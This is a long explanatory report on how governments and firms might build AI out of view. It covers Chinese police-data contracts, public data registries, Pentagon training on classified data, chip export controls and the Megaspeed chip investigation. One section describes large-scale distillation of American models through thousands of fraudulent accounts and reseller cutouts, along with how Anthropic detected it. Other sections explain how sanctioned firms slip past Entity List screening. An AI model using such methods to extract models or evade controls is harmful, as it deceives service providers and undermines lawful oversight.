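5. They counted each company's software releases before and after its first police contract, using the government's registration records.

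Any police contract brings a company money, reputation and contacts. The economists compared companies that all had police contracts, so they could separate the effect of the data from most of these other benefits. After adjusting for differences between companies and trends over time, they found that a company had released about 5.8 additional commercial products three years after a data-scarce contract, and about 7.7 after a data-rich one. The difference of 1.9 products, or 20.2 percent of what the companies had released before, is the estimated effect of the extra data. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products, so the effect could be fairly small.

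Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 additional products for government customers, which means the police work did not crowd out the commercial work. (The study gives this as an increase of 51.9 percent. Measured against the pre-contract average in its own table, it would be about 37 percent.)

The companies with data-rich contracts were already older and had more capital, which might explain their success. But the gap between the two groups had not been widening before the contracts, and the result held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a company's home province. The measurements are a bigger weakness. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality, and the program that sorted them by intended customer had a median accuracy of only 72 percent. A police department with many cameras may also have let its contractor see very little of the footage.

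The police were not hiding the contracts, camera purchases or software registrations, which were all public. But the study came out as a working paper only in August 2020, when the oldest contracts were about seven years old. Foreign researchers would have more trouble repeating it now that Tianyancha is hard to use from abroad. If a government institute had trained the software itself, there would have been no contract with a company to find.

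### China's registry of public data

China's National Data Administration, founded in 2023, is trying to bring more government records into commercial use. This matters for AI because leading developers have largely used up the open web, and the scarce data now sits inside companies and institutions, according to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

China's trial rules for "authorized operation" let a ministry or local government choose an organization to process its data and offer the resulting products on the market. If the data came from another agency, that agency has to agree. Datong, a city in Shanxi province, has published a plan for "usable but not visible" data, under which the raw data stays inside the government's systems and businesses get only what the operator makes from it.

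Agencies must list the data they release this way in a national registry, but the registration rules only encourage them to list the rest. By the end of 2025 the registry covered every province and had more than 130,000 entries, according to a report from a government conference, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). The registry is therefore a good guide to the data officials want businesses to use, but a secret project's data could be missing from it without anyone breaking the rules.

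The registry may become more complete. An official quoted by China Daily said authorized operation was still at an early stage, and MLex's *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries* (2026) reports plans to expand the registry and hold departments more accountable for developing their data.

A newer platform is meant to combine data from many agencies specifically for AI training. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, the data would stay in different places under central management, and officially approved exchanges let the government track where it goes. This tracking makes secrecy harder to keep. Foreign analysts can't read the exchanges' logs, but a spy who obtained them might learn which laboratory had received which records.

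### Training on American secrets

The United States has similar plans. The order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 called for scientific models trained on the federal government's research data. In March 2026 news emerged of a more sensitive plan, to let AI companies train models on classified military data.

Models could already read classified documents to answer questions, but this left the models unchanged, whereas training on the documents would alter them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the training would take place in accredited data centers, on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see it. Outsiders might know which company's model was copied, and even use the public version, without knowing what the copy had learned.

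The Pentagon's plan to have AI companies train models on classified data became known because a defense official described it to MIT Technology Review. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* summarizes that article and the main risk it describes, that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the model. A user without the right clearance might then get the model to repeat them, so secret training data can leak through the finished model as well as through the people who handled it.

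The Pentagon has been more open about using AI than about training it. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others to put their systems on classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*).

### What state records cannot teach

Government records can make a model very good at particular jobs, such as matching faces, reading X-rays or transcribing phone calls in a regional dialect. A general model also has to write programs, explain contracts and plan trips, which it learns to do from an enormous variety of books, web pages and computer code. Developers increasingly add task data, which consists of examples of work with a way to check whether the model has done it correctly.

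The size of a government's archives is a misleading measure of their value as training data. By the end of June 2026, China had about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" totaling over 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take up about 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes each. The Chinese datasets are about 26,000 times as large. But a single street camera recording at 4 megabits per second fills 60 terabytes in less than four years, and that footage could not be expected to teach a model to program.

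Chinese officials know about the gaps. *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a draft policy translated by CSET, treats data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for robots and other systems that operate in the physical world. The city of Beijing has published a list of datasets that developers need, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), which includes first-person video of hands manipulating objects, three-dimensional design files, and force readings from robot grippers. Police and tax archives probably contain little of this, so somebody has to request it, and in this case the request was public.

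A government could also order state-owned companies to hand over their software, manuals and engineers' work logs. This material would be much closer to what a general model needs than the government's own records, but many more people would know about the secret project. Ordinary text is easier to get, because free archives such as Common Crawl hold much of the web. Good task data is harder to get, and some developers have taken it from their competitors' models.

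### Distillation and the seller's logs

To distill a stronger model, a developer first has to collect that model's answers. If the model is available only as an online service, the company that runs it, which has the most reason to object, receives every request and can see which account sent it.

A single request usually looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for an expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

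| Developer | Exchanges | What helped Anthropic identify it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and technical traces, with timing that fit its published product plans |

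The developers had used resellers as cutouts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic still noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Among the earlier cases, only the CIA's surveillance of Khan gave an outsider such a close view of a project in progress.

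Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

Anthropic competes with these developers and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to make the campaigns sound important. The public cannot inspect its logs. Anthropic also cannot count the campaigns it missed.

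On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies traced the activity to at least late 2024 and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18 American models. They thought leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it, so the advisory, if correct, reveals the methods of six companies rather than a secret state program.

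Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies also said in the advisory that DeepSeek's claim to have built R1 with trivial computing power was false, because the company had trained the model partly on distilled data. An observer who doesn't know where the data came from could overestimate how good a developer's algorithms are or underestimate how many chips it needs.

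China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges had no basis in fact or law. Its statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), describes distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. It did not address the fraudulent accounts, but it complained that American companies' geographic restrictions were unfair.

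The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* shows that the agencies accept it as a legitimate technique in their advisory. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as treating small or authorized distillation as normal, but industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft. However, a Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that neither China nor the United States has a legal definition of distillation that a company could readily use in court.

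It is also unclear how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, cites an American official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

Reuters found evidence of distillation in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, without needing any company's logs. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples. OpenAI would have had trouble picking out those 5,000 requests among the billions it receives, but the researchers disclosed them in the paper. Chinese military researchers have also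 published such accounts.

A secret project would presumably publish nothing. It could also keep its questions out of the seller's logs by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But the leading American companies do not release the weights of their best models, so the project would have to learn from a weaker one. Projects that rely on the best American models could lose access to them. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

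### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is material that a model or simulation generates. Distilled answers are one kind, but a developer can also use its own model. For example, it can have the model write many solutions to a programming problem, then run them and keep those that pass a test. This leaves no seller, website operator or labeling contractor who could notice. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, because otherwise the new model may learn the old one's mistakes.

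Generating training data with a model takes computing power, but probably no more than a well-equipped state has. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about 1.4 × 10²³ calculations. A thousand Nvidia H100s running at a fifth of their peak speed would finish in about eight days. At the same efficiency, the El Capitan supercomputer would take a little over four hours, and the run would be hard to distinguish from its usual work from outside the laboratory.

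## Renamed companies and subsidiaries on the US Entity List

A laboratory that generates its own training data still needs chips, and it has to give the seller a name to buy American ones. If that name is on the Entity List, the sale will probably not happen, so a listed organization has a reason to buy under another name or through a company not yet listed. Several have done so, and outsiders usually found the connection in public records, though often years later.

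### How the list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, started the Entity List in February 1997 to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It now uses the list for any foreign organization it has reasonable cause to consider a threat to American security or foreign policy. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add an organization by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

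An entry usually gives a name, any known aliases, addresses and the goods that require a license. The seller has to apply for the license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) generally presumes it will refuse the application. Some entries consist only of an address, so the seller needs to check anyone who operates there, whatever name they use.

Sellers mostly check customers with software that compares names. For a long time this matched the law fairly well, because the bureau applied its "legally distinct" standard. The restrictions covered a listed company's branches, even under different names, because a branch is legally part of the company. They did not cover a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person, unless the bureau listed it too. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), this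 held even for companies with extensive ties to a listed one. A seller who knew that the goods would go on to the listed parent still needed a license, but many sellers had no way of knowing.

### A university with a half-translated name

The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, China, builds supercomputers for the military. The bureau listed the university in February 2015 for using American processors in machines that the bureau believed were simulating nuclear explosions.

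After it was listed, the university kept buying goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). The bureau added the alias and the addresses on June 24, 2019, more than four years after the original listing.

A Chinese speaker would have recognized the alias at once, because "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "defense technology" and Hunan is the province that contains Changsha. A program that compares English words would have found only one match, "University".

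Spelling errors also cause problems. The bureau's notice twice misspells the new alias as "Guofang Kei" but spells it correctly in the entry. A screening page on the university, *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)*, lists both No. 54 Deya Road and No. 54 Beiya Road, which are probably the same building. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected typographical errors in 27 entries, 11 of them Chinese.

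### Inspur, also known as Wave

Inspur began as a state-owned electronics factory and made transistors for China's first satellite in 1970. It later worked with Cisco, IBM and Intel (Air Freight News, *In blacklisting Inspur, US targets partner used by Intel and IBM*) and became China's largest maker of servers. The bureau listed the parent company, Inspur Group, on March 2, 2023.

Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* reports that after the bureau listed Inspur, chip companies tried to work out whether they had to stop supplying its subsidiaries. The bureau added six of the subsidiaries to the list on March 25, 2025, two years and three weeks after it had listed the parent. It said that they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use.

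The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives eight aliases for Inspur's main server subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, including IEIT Systems, Wave Electronic, Chao Chao Electronic and Incumber Electronic. Inspur's Chinese name is Langchao, meaning "wave" or "tide". The subsidiary's address appears as No. 1036 on Inspur Road, on Wave Road and on Langchao Road. Most of the odder versions look like products of translation software rather than attempts to hide. Inspur Taiwan's aliases include "Number Media" and "Digital Cloud", which a search for "Inspur" would not find.

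Inspur also had a business in California. After the 2023 listing, it renamed the business Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, an account of a *New York Times* investigation based on trade records. Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including over $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Asia Times. The machines ended up serving Chinese customers.

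At least one of these sales seems to have been legal. Aivres found a Chinese customer, the startup INF Tech, for the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat. Indosat then bought 32 server racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips and installed them in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* points out that the Entity List did not include Indosat, INF Tech or Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder runs an AI institute.

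### New companies around Sugon and Huawei

The bureau added Sugon, another Chinese server maker, to the list in June 2019. In July Sugon sold its 30 percent stake in a manufacturer called Suma to a firm whose legal representative was Nie Hua, formerly Sugon's senior vice president. That December another Sugon vice president, surnamed Qin, founded Nettrix. Within six months Nettrix was one of China's largest makers of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*. The bureau listed both Suma and Nettrix in March 2025, on the same day as Inspur's subsidiaries. It cited their work on Chinese exascale supercomputers and their manufacturing for Sugon.

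The bureau has listed even more companies because of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips. It listed Huawei itself in May 2019 and by August 2020 had added 152 affiliates by name. Chip factories were harder to deal with because Huawei did not openly own them. In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was building chip plants under other companies' names. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) listed a group of chip makers in December 2024, including Qingdao Si'En, SwaySure and Pensun, which American officials connected with Huawei.

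Huawei is not known to hold a majority stake in any of the three. A company can supply another with engineers, designs and guaranteed orders without owning any of it, so the shareholder register would show nothing unusual.

### The 50 percent rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to avoid listing affiliates one at a time by automatically extending Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Its rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), took effect on September 29, 2025 and adopts an ownership test that the Treasury has long used for financial sanctions. The test adds together the stakes of different listed owners, including stakes they hold through other companies.

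Suppose two listed companies, Heron and Osprey, own 30 and 25 percent of a foreign chip designer called Finch, and unlisted investors own the rest.

| What happens | Heron's share | Osprey's share | Total | Does the rule apply to Finch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 30% | 25% | 55% | Yes |
| Osprey sells 5 points to an unlisted investor | 30% | 20% | 50% | Yes, because exactly half is enough |
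| Osprey sells 10 more points to that investor | 30% | 10% | 40% | No |
| Osprey instead sells 15 points to a company that Heron wholly owns | 45% | 10% | 55% | Yes |

If Finch owns half of another company, Wren, then Wren is also restricted whenever Finch is. This applies even though Heron and Osprey, which start with a combined 55 percent of Finch, indirectly own only 27.5 percent of Wren. Once their total stake in Finch falls to 40 percent, the automatic restriction no longer covers Finch or Wren, even if Finch's engineers, products and customers are the same as before.

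A seller would still have to check further if Heron held a large minority stake in Finch or if the two companies shared directors, because the bureau treats either as a warning sign. A seller who knows that Finch has a shareholder on the Entity List, but not how large its stake is, must find out or get a license. The bureau can also add Finch itself to the list at any time. But a seller who finds that Heron owns 40 percent of Finch can usually go ahead, even if Heron chooses Finch's chief executive.

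Under the rule, a seller could be liable for supplying a restricted affiliate even if it didn't know who owned the affiliate. The bureau acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer be complete and that sellers would struggle to identify the owners of private companies. Many sellers would have had to buy ownership records from a commercial data provider, and foreign access to Chinese ownership records has worsened since 2022.

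In the Inspur case, the rule would also have missed Aivres, an American company. Corporate records cited in Law in Action's *The Cat-and-Mouse Game* show that Inspur Group owned only a third of Inspur Electronic, which owned all of Aivres. If the rule had existed in March 2023, Inspur Group's listing alone would not have covered Inspur Electronic unless other listed companies owned at least another sixth of it. Aivres would not have been covered even after the bureau listed Inspur Electronic by name, because the rule applies only to foreign companies.

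### Suspended until January

The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. In exchange, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

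The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links this extension to the wider truce. In response, China suspended its measures against certain American companies on its unreliable entity list for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

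As of December 2026, the old standard applies again, so a legally separate subsidiary is restricted only if the bureau has listed it. The rule will return in January unless the bureau extends the suspension again.

For advanced AI chips the gap is smaller. Since November 2023 a separate rule has required a license to export them to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company is located. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this rule remains in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. The rule applies whether or not a company is on the Entity List, so a company can't avoid it by changing its name if the seller knows who the parent is. But the rule does not cover a sale from Nvidia to a company in California, which is not an export, or a later shipment to an Indonesian telecommunications company with no Chinese parent.

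### Ordinary reasons for a new name

Companies often change their names and sell subsidiaries for reasons other than concealment, as when Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. Chinese companies' names can also cause confusion because the legal name is in Chinese, and a bank, a customs broker and the company's own marketing department may each translate it differently.

The Entity List also gives companies honest reasons to restructure. If suppliers avoid a subsidiary because they are unsure about its status, selling it may save the business. An executive whose employer can no longer buy the best chips may reasonably leave and start a company that can. The government's ownership threshold also gives owners a reason to reduce their stakes.

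A name change or a sale of shares proves little by itself. Whether the listed company still makes the decisions or receives the goods matters more. Nettrix's founding is consistent with either sanctions evasion or a legitimate new business. Semiconductor Packaging News' *Sugon spin-off helps China evade US chip bans* reports accusations that Nettrix sold servers with Intel and Nvidia chips to sanctioned organizations, and that the company denies violating sanctions. Inspur Group did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the 2025 listings.

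The case of the university in Changsha looks more like evasion, since after being listed it used both a different name and addresses that weren't on the list. But the bureau published no order forms, so outsiders can't tell whether the university chose the name to deceive sellers or a purchasing clerk just translated half of it.

### What stays the same

A renamed company keeps most of its other identifying details, but a newly founded company has new ones, so investigators have to look at who runs it.

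| Identifier | Company that changes its name | New company with the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number | Stays the same | New |
| Directors and staff | Mostly stay | Often overlap, and old filings show where they worked |
| Address | Stays until the company moves | Sometimes shared |
| Patents | Patent numbers and inventors stay | Old inventors may appear on new patents |
| Tender history | Old contracts remain under the old name | May have the same customers |

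The simplest way to identify a renamed company is by its registration number, an 18-character code that every Chinese company keeps when it changes its name. The Entity List entries for Inspur's subsidiaries and Nettrix don't include this code. OpenSanctions' *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)*, an entry in a public database of sanctioned organizations, lists no registration number for the university. Publishing the codes would make renamed companies easy to find, but it wouldn't help with new ones.

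A shared address can connect a new company to others. Sugon's 2019 entry and Nettrix's 2025 entry both include No. 15, Haitai Huake Street, in Tianjin. Nettrix, Suma and a third company also share No. 88, Nansong Road, in Kunshan. These two addresses are much better clues than the crowded Beijing software park where Sugon and Nettrix both have offices.

In March 2025 the bureau listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, and said that they had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes. The academy's entry includes suite B201D-1 on the third floor of a building in Beijing, and the company's address is suite B201C-1 on the same floor.

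Old personnel records can be even more useful because nobody wrote them with the Entity List in mind. Asia Times looked back to Sugon's 2014 public share offering in Shanghai, when the company named 321 core employees who could receive stock options. Qin, who later founded Nettrix, was 19th on the list. Nie Hua, whose firm later bought the stake in Suma, was already a senior executive at Sugon. These connections had been public for five years before Sugon had a reason to hide them.

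Tenders are useful because the buyer publishes them, so a supplier can't keep its name out. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for a *New York Times* investigation published in August 2024. It identified 12 state-affiliated organizations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips and found organizations from the Entity List in the same documents. A renamed company may also reveal its former identity when it bids, since bidders often have to describe their earlier work.

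### How long new names stayed off the list

| Name | Starting date | Date of listing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunan Guofang Keji University | University listed, February 2015 | June 2019 | 4 years, 4 months |
| Inspur's six subsidiaries | Parent listed, March 2023 | March 2025 | 2 years |
| Nettrix | Founded, December 2019 | March 2025 | 5 years, 3 months |
| Suma | Sugon listed, June 2019 | March 2025 | 5 years, 9 months |

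These are delays in listing, which may be much longer than delays in detection. The university may not have started using its alias until well after 2015. The government may also have known about some of the companies for years but waited to list them because it was still gathering evidence or did not want to upset trade talks. Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay for a list with many hundreds of Chinese entries, and nobody can count the undiscovered affiliates.

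Journalists sometimes reported on a company before the bureau listed it, as the *New York Times* did with Nettrix in August 2024, more than seven months before its listing. But Nettrix had been founded more than four years before the article. The delay was probably that long because few people were looking, and they had thousands of other companies to check. Secrecy can't explain much of it, because Nettrix sold servers openly and its founder's career was on record. In other cases ownership can be obscure, and C4ADS (2026) describes a web of possible Chinese owners behind Megaspeed.

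Public discovery does not necessarily stop the sales. Press coverage of the March 2025 listings already identified Inspur Electronic as the owner of Aivres, but Aivres kept exporting servers until at least February 2026. In November 2026, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 2026) reported that two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese owners. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reported that one of them had changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. This description fits Aivres. By then the new name no longer hid much, but the company could still buy chips because it was American.

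## The Megaspeed case and Nvidia servers in China

Aivres was one company in a larger trade in Nvidia chips, much of it through Southeast Asia. Another was Megaspeed, a data center operator in Singapore. Since 2024, American officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain chips they could not legally import. In November and December 2026, reporters searched Chinese loan records and company registers and found hundreds of AI servers at firms connected with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. They used much the same method as the investigators of Khan's network, but worked mostly from business records.

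### The companies around Megaspeed

Alice Huang had a background in banking and investment management, according to CNA's *Alice Huang, Chinese businesswoman tied to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025. The company became widely known a year later because American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

Reuters used corporate records to connect her with several Chinese companies, mainly through her sister, Huang Yu, and the investment executive Kang Wei, whom it identifies as her husband. China Money Network retells the findings in detail:

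| Company | What it does | Recorded connection |
|---|---|---|
| 7Road Holdings | Makes games | Its former foreign subsidiary took the name Megaspeed in 2023 |
| Century Huatong | Makes games and invests in data centers | Owns part of 7Road, and 70 percent of a company where Alice Huang was once a director |
| Shanghai Century Longteng | Founded Century Litong | Kang was its executive director in 2022, and an investment company linked to him and Huang Yu once held shares |
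| Century Litong | Rents out AI servers | Began in 2023 as a subsidiary of Shanghai Century Longteng |
| Wuhu Century Longteng | Runs a data center in Anhui province | Huang Yu controlled it until early 2026 |

Some of these connections are weaker than they look. By mid-2024, a manufacturer called Lettall Electronic owned all of Century Litong. For most of the time it was leasing the servers described below, Century Litong's only connection to the family in the registers was through its former owners.

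*Alice Huang chip network* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the *Financial Times*'s attempt to explain how the companies are connected, which draws on hundreds of filings and more than a dozen sources. After the United States listed Inspur in 2023, some of Inspur's Chinese clients turned to Century Huatong. People familiar with the plan said the solution was an offshore shell company presented as a "neocloud", a firm that rents out AI chips. Megaspeed fits that description. The newspaper added that the companies involved did not necessarily know about the whole arrangement, which is common when buyers use intermediaries to hide their role.

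### Servers listed as security for loans

Reuters examined dozens of filings in a credit registry at China's central bank. The registry tracks equipment that companies use to secure loans and other financing. According to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), the filings list up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of equipment for connecting them. The 764 seem to come from two companies:

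| Borrower and date | Equipment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Century Litong, five leases from May to December 2024 | Up to 512 servers | 1.42 billion yuan, or about $200 million |
| Wuhu Century Longteng, a loan from Ping An Bank in April 2026 | 252 "modules" | $70 million |

The $200 million is the declared value of the leased servers, while the $70 million is the size of the loan. Banks usually lend less than the collateral is worth, so the modules may have been worth more than $70 million.

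Reuters may also have counted some servers twice. i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026) notes that the figures may not represent separate purchases. One filing lists 128 servers worth up to $450,000 each, or $57.6 million at most. In another, an arm of the state-backed aviation and defense group AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million. Century Litong may have leased two nearly identical batches or financed one batch twice. If there was only one batch, the total would be at most 636 servers.

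Four of the five leases place the equipment at the Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing center, a $6.3 billion complex that Century Huatong developed in Shanghai. Tencent owns about 10 percent of Century Huatong, and in 2020 it announced a partnership with the local district government to develop the center. Tencent now says that it never owned or operated the project, that others used its name without permission, and that it has had no commercial relationship with Megaspeed. The filings don't show who rented the servers from Century Litong, so they don't contradict Tencent's account.

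An inventory for the same center lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 networking cards. Large AI clusters often have one such card for each AI chip. At that ratio, 10,000 cards would serve about 1,250 eight-chip servers, more than twice as many as all five leases cover. The center may therefore have held many servers that were not pledged as collateral, but the cards could also have been spares.

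The Reuters records do not establish that any of the servers contained chips the United States had barred from China, or when and how the servers arrived.

### What "989 PFLOPs" can tell

One filing comes close to identifying the chips. It lists the batch of 128 servers as having eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 in all, and a computing power of "989 PFLOPs" (a PFLOP, or petaflop, is a quadrillion calculations per second). That is about 0.966 petaflops per chip, or 966 trillion calculations per second.

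Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion calculations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Two of its other chips, the H200 and the H800, have the same rating, which doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The H800 is a version with slower connections, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the first American export limits.

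| Chip | Rating, in trillions of calculations per second | 1,024 chips, in PFLOPs | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 152 | Yes, in 2024 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,013 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,013 | No |
| H200 | 989 | 1,013 | Not until a decision in December 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 2,250 | About 2,300 | No |

None of these gives exactly 989 for the whole batch. But a single chip's rating has the same digits, so whoever filled in the form probably multiplied it by 1,000 instead of 1,024, or copied it and changed the unit.

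If the filing is roughly right, it rules out both the H20, which Nvidia was making for the Chinese market in 2024, and the much faster B200. It isn't enough to tell the other three chips apart. A company could legally have imported H800s in the summer of 2023 and leased them a year later, but somebody would have had to get around the export controls to supply H100s.

H800s do appear in filings of this kind. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report about Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore. Aperia bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and Chinese government filings later linked the servers to a firm in Shanghai. Bloomberg did not say how the firm acquired them or whether Alice Huang was involved.

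### Looking up the serial numbers

A week after the Reuters report, the *New York Times* learned more from the same kind of record, in an article that the Straits Times carried as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The *New York Times* reporters read hundreds of pages of filings about servers that companies had pledged as collateral. The filings never mention Nvidia and describe the machines only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", but they include serial numbers. The reporters compared these with records on the websites of the two manufacturers, Super Micro of California and Gigabyte of Taiwan, to identify the processors inside.

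They found nearly 400 servers at three companies in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia. Most had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwell chips. H200s have been legal to export to China since December 2025, but many of the filings are older. A Bloomberg investigation had already reported Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center in mid-November (Moon, 2026, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*).

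A serial number is much stronger evidence than a performance rating, because it belongs to one machine and the manufacturer recorded what it put in that machine. The evidence still depends on the borrower having entered the number honestly. The Reuters and *Times* counts can't be added together, because both include servers at Wuhu Century Longteng. Some of the machines that Reuters could not identify may be among those the *Times* identified.

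Serial numbers also don't show how a server got to China. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies linked to the family. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into the matter. Both could have sold to an honest distributor without knowing about the later sales, because such machines often pass through several middlemen.

Nvidia's defense is similar. On December 1 its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told members of Congress in a written statement that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. The second claim could be true even if every serial number is correct, because it concerns what Nvidia believed about its customers. The day before, the company had announced that it would require foreign buyers to use software that tracks the location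 of its technology, which should make it harder to claim ignorance in future.

If each of the 400 servers has eight chips, they hold about 3,200 chips in total. Under the assumptions used earlier for El Capitan, that many H100s would need about eleven months to train a model like the largest Llama 3, even if they were all in one building. That many chips would be useful to a Chinese AI company, but the leading American developers have far more.

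Alice Huang helped ship at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*. The equipment that Reuters found is worth less than 4 percent of that. The rest may be in data centers outside China, or in China with owners who didn't borrow against it.

### Government money and a defense group's lease

The AVIC lease is one of two findings that have raised the question of whether the Chinese military was involved. In such a lease, the finance company normally owns the equipment until the customer has paid, so an arm of a defense group may have been the legal owner of 128 AI servers. But a company that finances equipment doesn't usually decide how it is used, and Century Litong, not AVIC, had the use of the servers. Large state groups also often run leasing businesses to make money.

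Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm, estimated in a confidential analysis that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had flowed through companies linked to Alice Huang's family or business associates. The money paid for technology projects, including data centers that received Nvidia chips. The *New York Times* reported the estimate on November 20, along with its own review of corporate filings, according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The *Times* also described extensive but mostly indirect links between these companies and state-owned contractors that supply the People's Liberation Army.

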